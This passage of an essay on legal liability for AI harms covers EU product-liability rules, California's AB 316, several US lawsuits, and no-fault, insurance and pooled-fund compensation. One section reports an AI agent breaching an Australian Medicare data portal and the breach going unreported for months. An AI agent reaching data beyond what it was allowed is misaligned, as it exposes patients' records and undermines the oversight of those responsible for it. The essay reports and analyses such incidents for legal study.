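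These rules don't help the refused applicant, because the European Union directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Under its recitals, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" don't trigger liability by themselves. She suffered pure economic loss, meaning she lost money without suffering an injury or damage to property.

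The same limit applies to AI agents that handle money. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for savings it loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have covered more kinds of harm. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any damage that a country's own law compensates. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the model's output.

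The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee agreement on it. The proposed rules might have helped the applicant if the developer had left bad records in the training data, because the developer would have had to show that those records didn't cause her refusal. She would still have had to prove fault, so the rules would not have helped her if everyone had taken reasonable care.

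The withdrawn proposal may return in some form. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new law. Later that month, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

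For now, a European applicant would have to rely mainly on other laws. Data-protection law entitles people to information about automated decisions, often to human review, and to compensation for harm caused by a violation. Equality law forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex. But if the lender followed the data rules and the refusal depended on a random seed rather than on her race or sex, neither law clearly entitles her to compensation.

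### California and two lawsuits

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law comes close to rejecting the idea that self-programming leaves nobody liable, at least as a defence in court. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A developer who took reasonable care therefore loses only one defence, and she might not have needed it.

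Two federal cases show how far American courts have gone with existing law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. In July 2024, a judge in California let part of his discrimination case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. At that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she decided only that they could support a claim, so Hilbert overstates the ruling in writing that the company "was held liable". In May 2025, she let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

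The remaining claims avoid the problem of intent that Bathaee described, because Mobley can try to prove that the software has an unjustified effect on a protected group. He may be able to do this with statistics, without explaining any particular rejection. But someone whose rejection was a one-off error can't argue this way.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. His mother sued the company behind it and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company argued that the US Constitution's free-speech protections covered the chatbot's output, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Hilbert explains that Google remained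 in the case because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so a trial won't decide those questions.

In 2026, a jury found against Meta and Google in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a related case about social media rather than chatbots, and awarded punitive damages as well as compensation. Hilbert reports that the judge distinguished design decisions, such as beauty filters and features that maximise use, from decisions about what to publish, which a federal law protects. As with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, the case was about features that people had chosen, so nobody had to explain an individual output of a model.

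### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Information Age* reported in November that the government had not learned of the breach until September and that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Suppose the agent had exposed a patient's records and she wanted compensation. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. So she would have to show that someone at the company intended the invasion or recklessly ignored the risk, which is the kind of test Bathaee thought would fail. Europe's new directive wouldn't help a patient in the same position there, because it doesn't cover privacy infringements on their own.

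The delay in telling the government may be easier to attribute to someone than the breach itself. If people at OpenAI knew about the breach before September, somebody decided not to report it sooner, or neglected to. The prime minister can call the incident unacceptable and propose new rules without showing that any particular person was at fault. But that doesn't determine who would have to compensate patients if an agent did more serious damage.

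### Paying without finding a wrongdoer

The law can compensate a victim without identifying anyone who did wrong. The table lists several ways of doing this and, for comparison, negligence, which requires proof of wrongdoing, and informed consent, where the victim agrees to bear the risk.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | What the victim must show | Is proof of fault necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
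| Negligence | The careless person or company | Fault, causation and damage | Yes |
| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | Defect, causation and damage | No |
| No-fault compensation by a company | The company that sells or uses the model | That the model's error caused the harm | No |
| Pooled fund | Everyone who pays into it | Harm that the fund covers | No |
| Informed consent | The victim, for the risks she accepted | Usually that the harm went beyond those risks | Usually |

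Insurance can support any of the first three. It spreads the cost among many companies without changing which of them is liable.

Bathaee doubts that strict liability suits AI, since a developer who can't predict a model's harmful effects can't take precautions or buy the right amount of insurance. But insurers can set a premium without knowing who will be harmed. Suppose half of the lender's 80 errors per thousand applications are wrongful refusals, and each costs the applicant $500. The total is $20,000, or $20 per application, which an insurer can work out without understanding the model. His objection is stronger for new kinds of harm, for which nobody has figures. He also worries that unpredictable costs would keep small companies out of the market. Insurance would only partly solve this if insurers charged newcomers more.

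Berber and Srećković see great practical advantages in no-fault compensation, because the victim doesn't have to find the culprit or the exact source of the error. They also think the public may find it fairer if the company that profits from a model pays for the harm, rather than the person harmed. But they object that AI may be so profitable that companies treat compensation as a minor expense and have no financial reason to behave better.

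But a company's financial incentive to prevent errors depends on whether prevention costs less than the compensation it saves, not on the company's total profit. Suppose that reviewing borderline applications by hand would cost a lender $5,000 per thousand applications and prevent half of the wrongful refusals. If the lender had to compensate everyone it wrongly refused, the review would save it $10,000 in compensation and be worth doing however rich the lender was. If only one victim in ten claimed, the review would save just $1,000, and a lender that cared only about money would skip it. The objection is therefore serious for loans, but mainly because most people who are wrongly refused never find out.

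Berber and Srećković also consider asking people to consent to the use of a model, as patients consent to the risks of surgery. Consent to surgery doesn't cover a reckless surgeon. With machine learning, though, it may be impossible to tell recklessness from an honest accident, so they fear that companies would use consent to excuse both. Consent would also mean little to someone who needs a loan if every lender uses a model. Under Europe's product rules, a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, or avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

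Hilbert thinks existing American law can handle most cases but leaves four gaps. The first is harm to which several companies contributed, for example when one supplies the data, another trains the model and a third deploys it. He suggests borrowing from the law on cleaning up polluted land, where each contributor is liable for its share and any contributor that thinks it owes less has to prove it. The second gap is the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model. His remedy resembles the European presumptions. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

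The third gap concerns what happens after a product leaves its maker, such as when a customer removes a model's safeguards. Hilbert would shift liability towards whoever made the change and clarify who must watch for problems afterwards. Similarly, under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The original maker remains liable for defects in the software updates it controls.

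The last gap is speed, because lawsuits take years while a chatbot can affect millions of people in a week. New liability rules would do little to close it, since a claimant can sue only after the harm has happened. Hilbert proposes an agency, modelled partly on the US Food and Drug Administration, that would have to authorise the riskiest systems before companies could sell them. The government institutes that now test AI models can't block or recall them.

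Hilbert also suggests pooled funds to supplement lawsuits based on fault when the cause of a harm is uncertain. The United States taxes every dose of certain vaccines to finance a fund for people who may have been injured by one. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for medical AI could pay the woman with melanoma without anyone deciding whether the app was defective.

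The European directive lets member states set up funds for people who receive no compensation under the product rules, but only for damage caused by defective products. Slovakia has chosen not to create one, according to Wolf Theiss. A fund for people refused loans would be harder to run, because someone would have to decide which applicants would have repaid.

A fund can also pay victims without anyone learning how to prevent the next error. If a fund had quietly compensated the patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over, researchers might never have had a reason to check what the algorithm was predicting.
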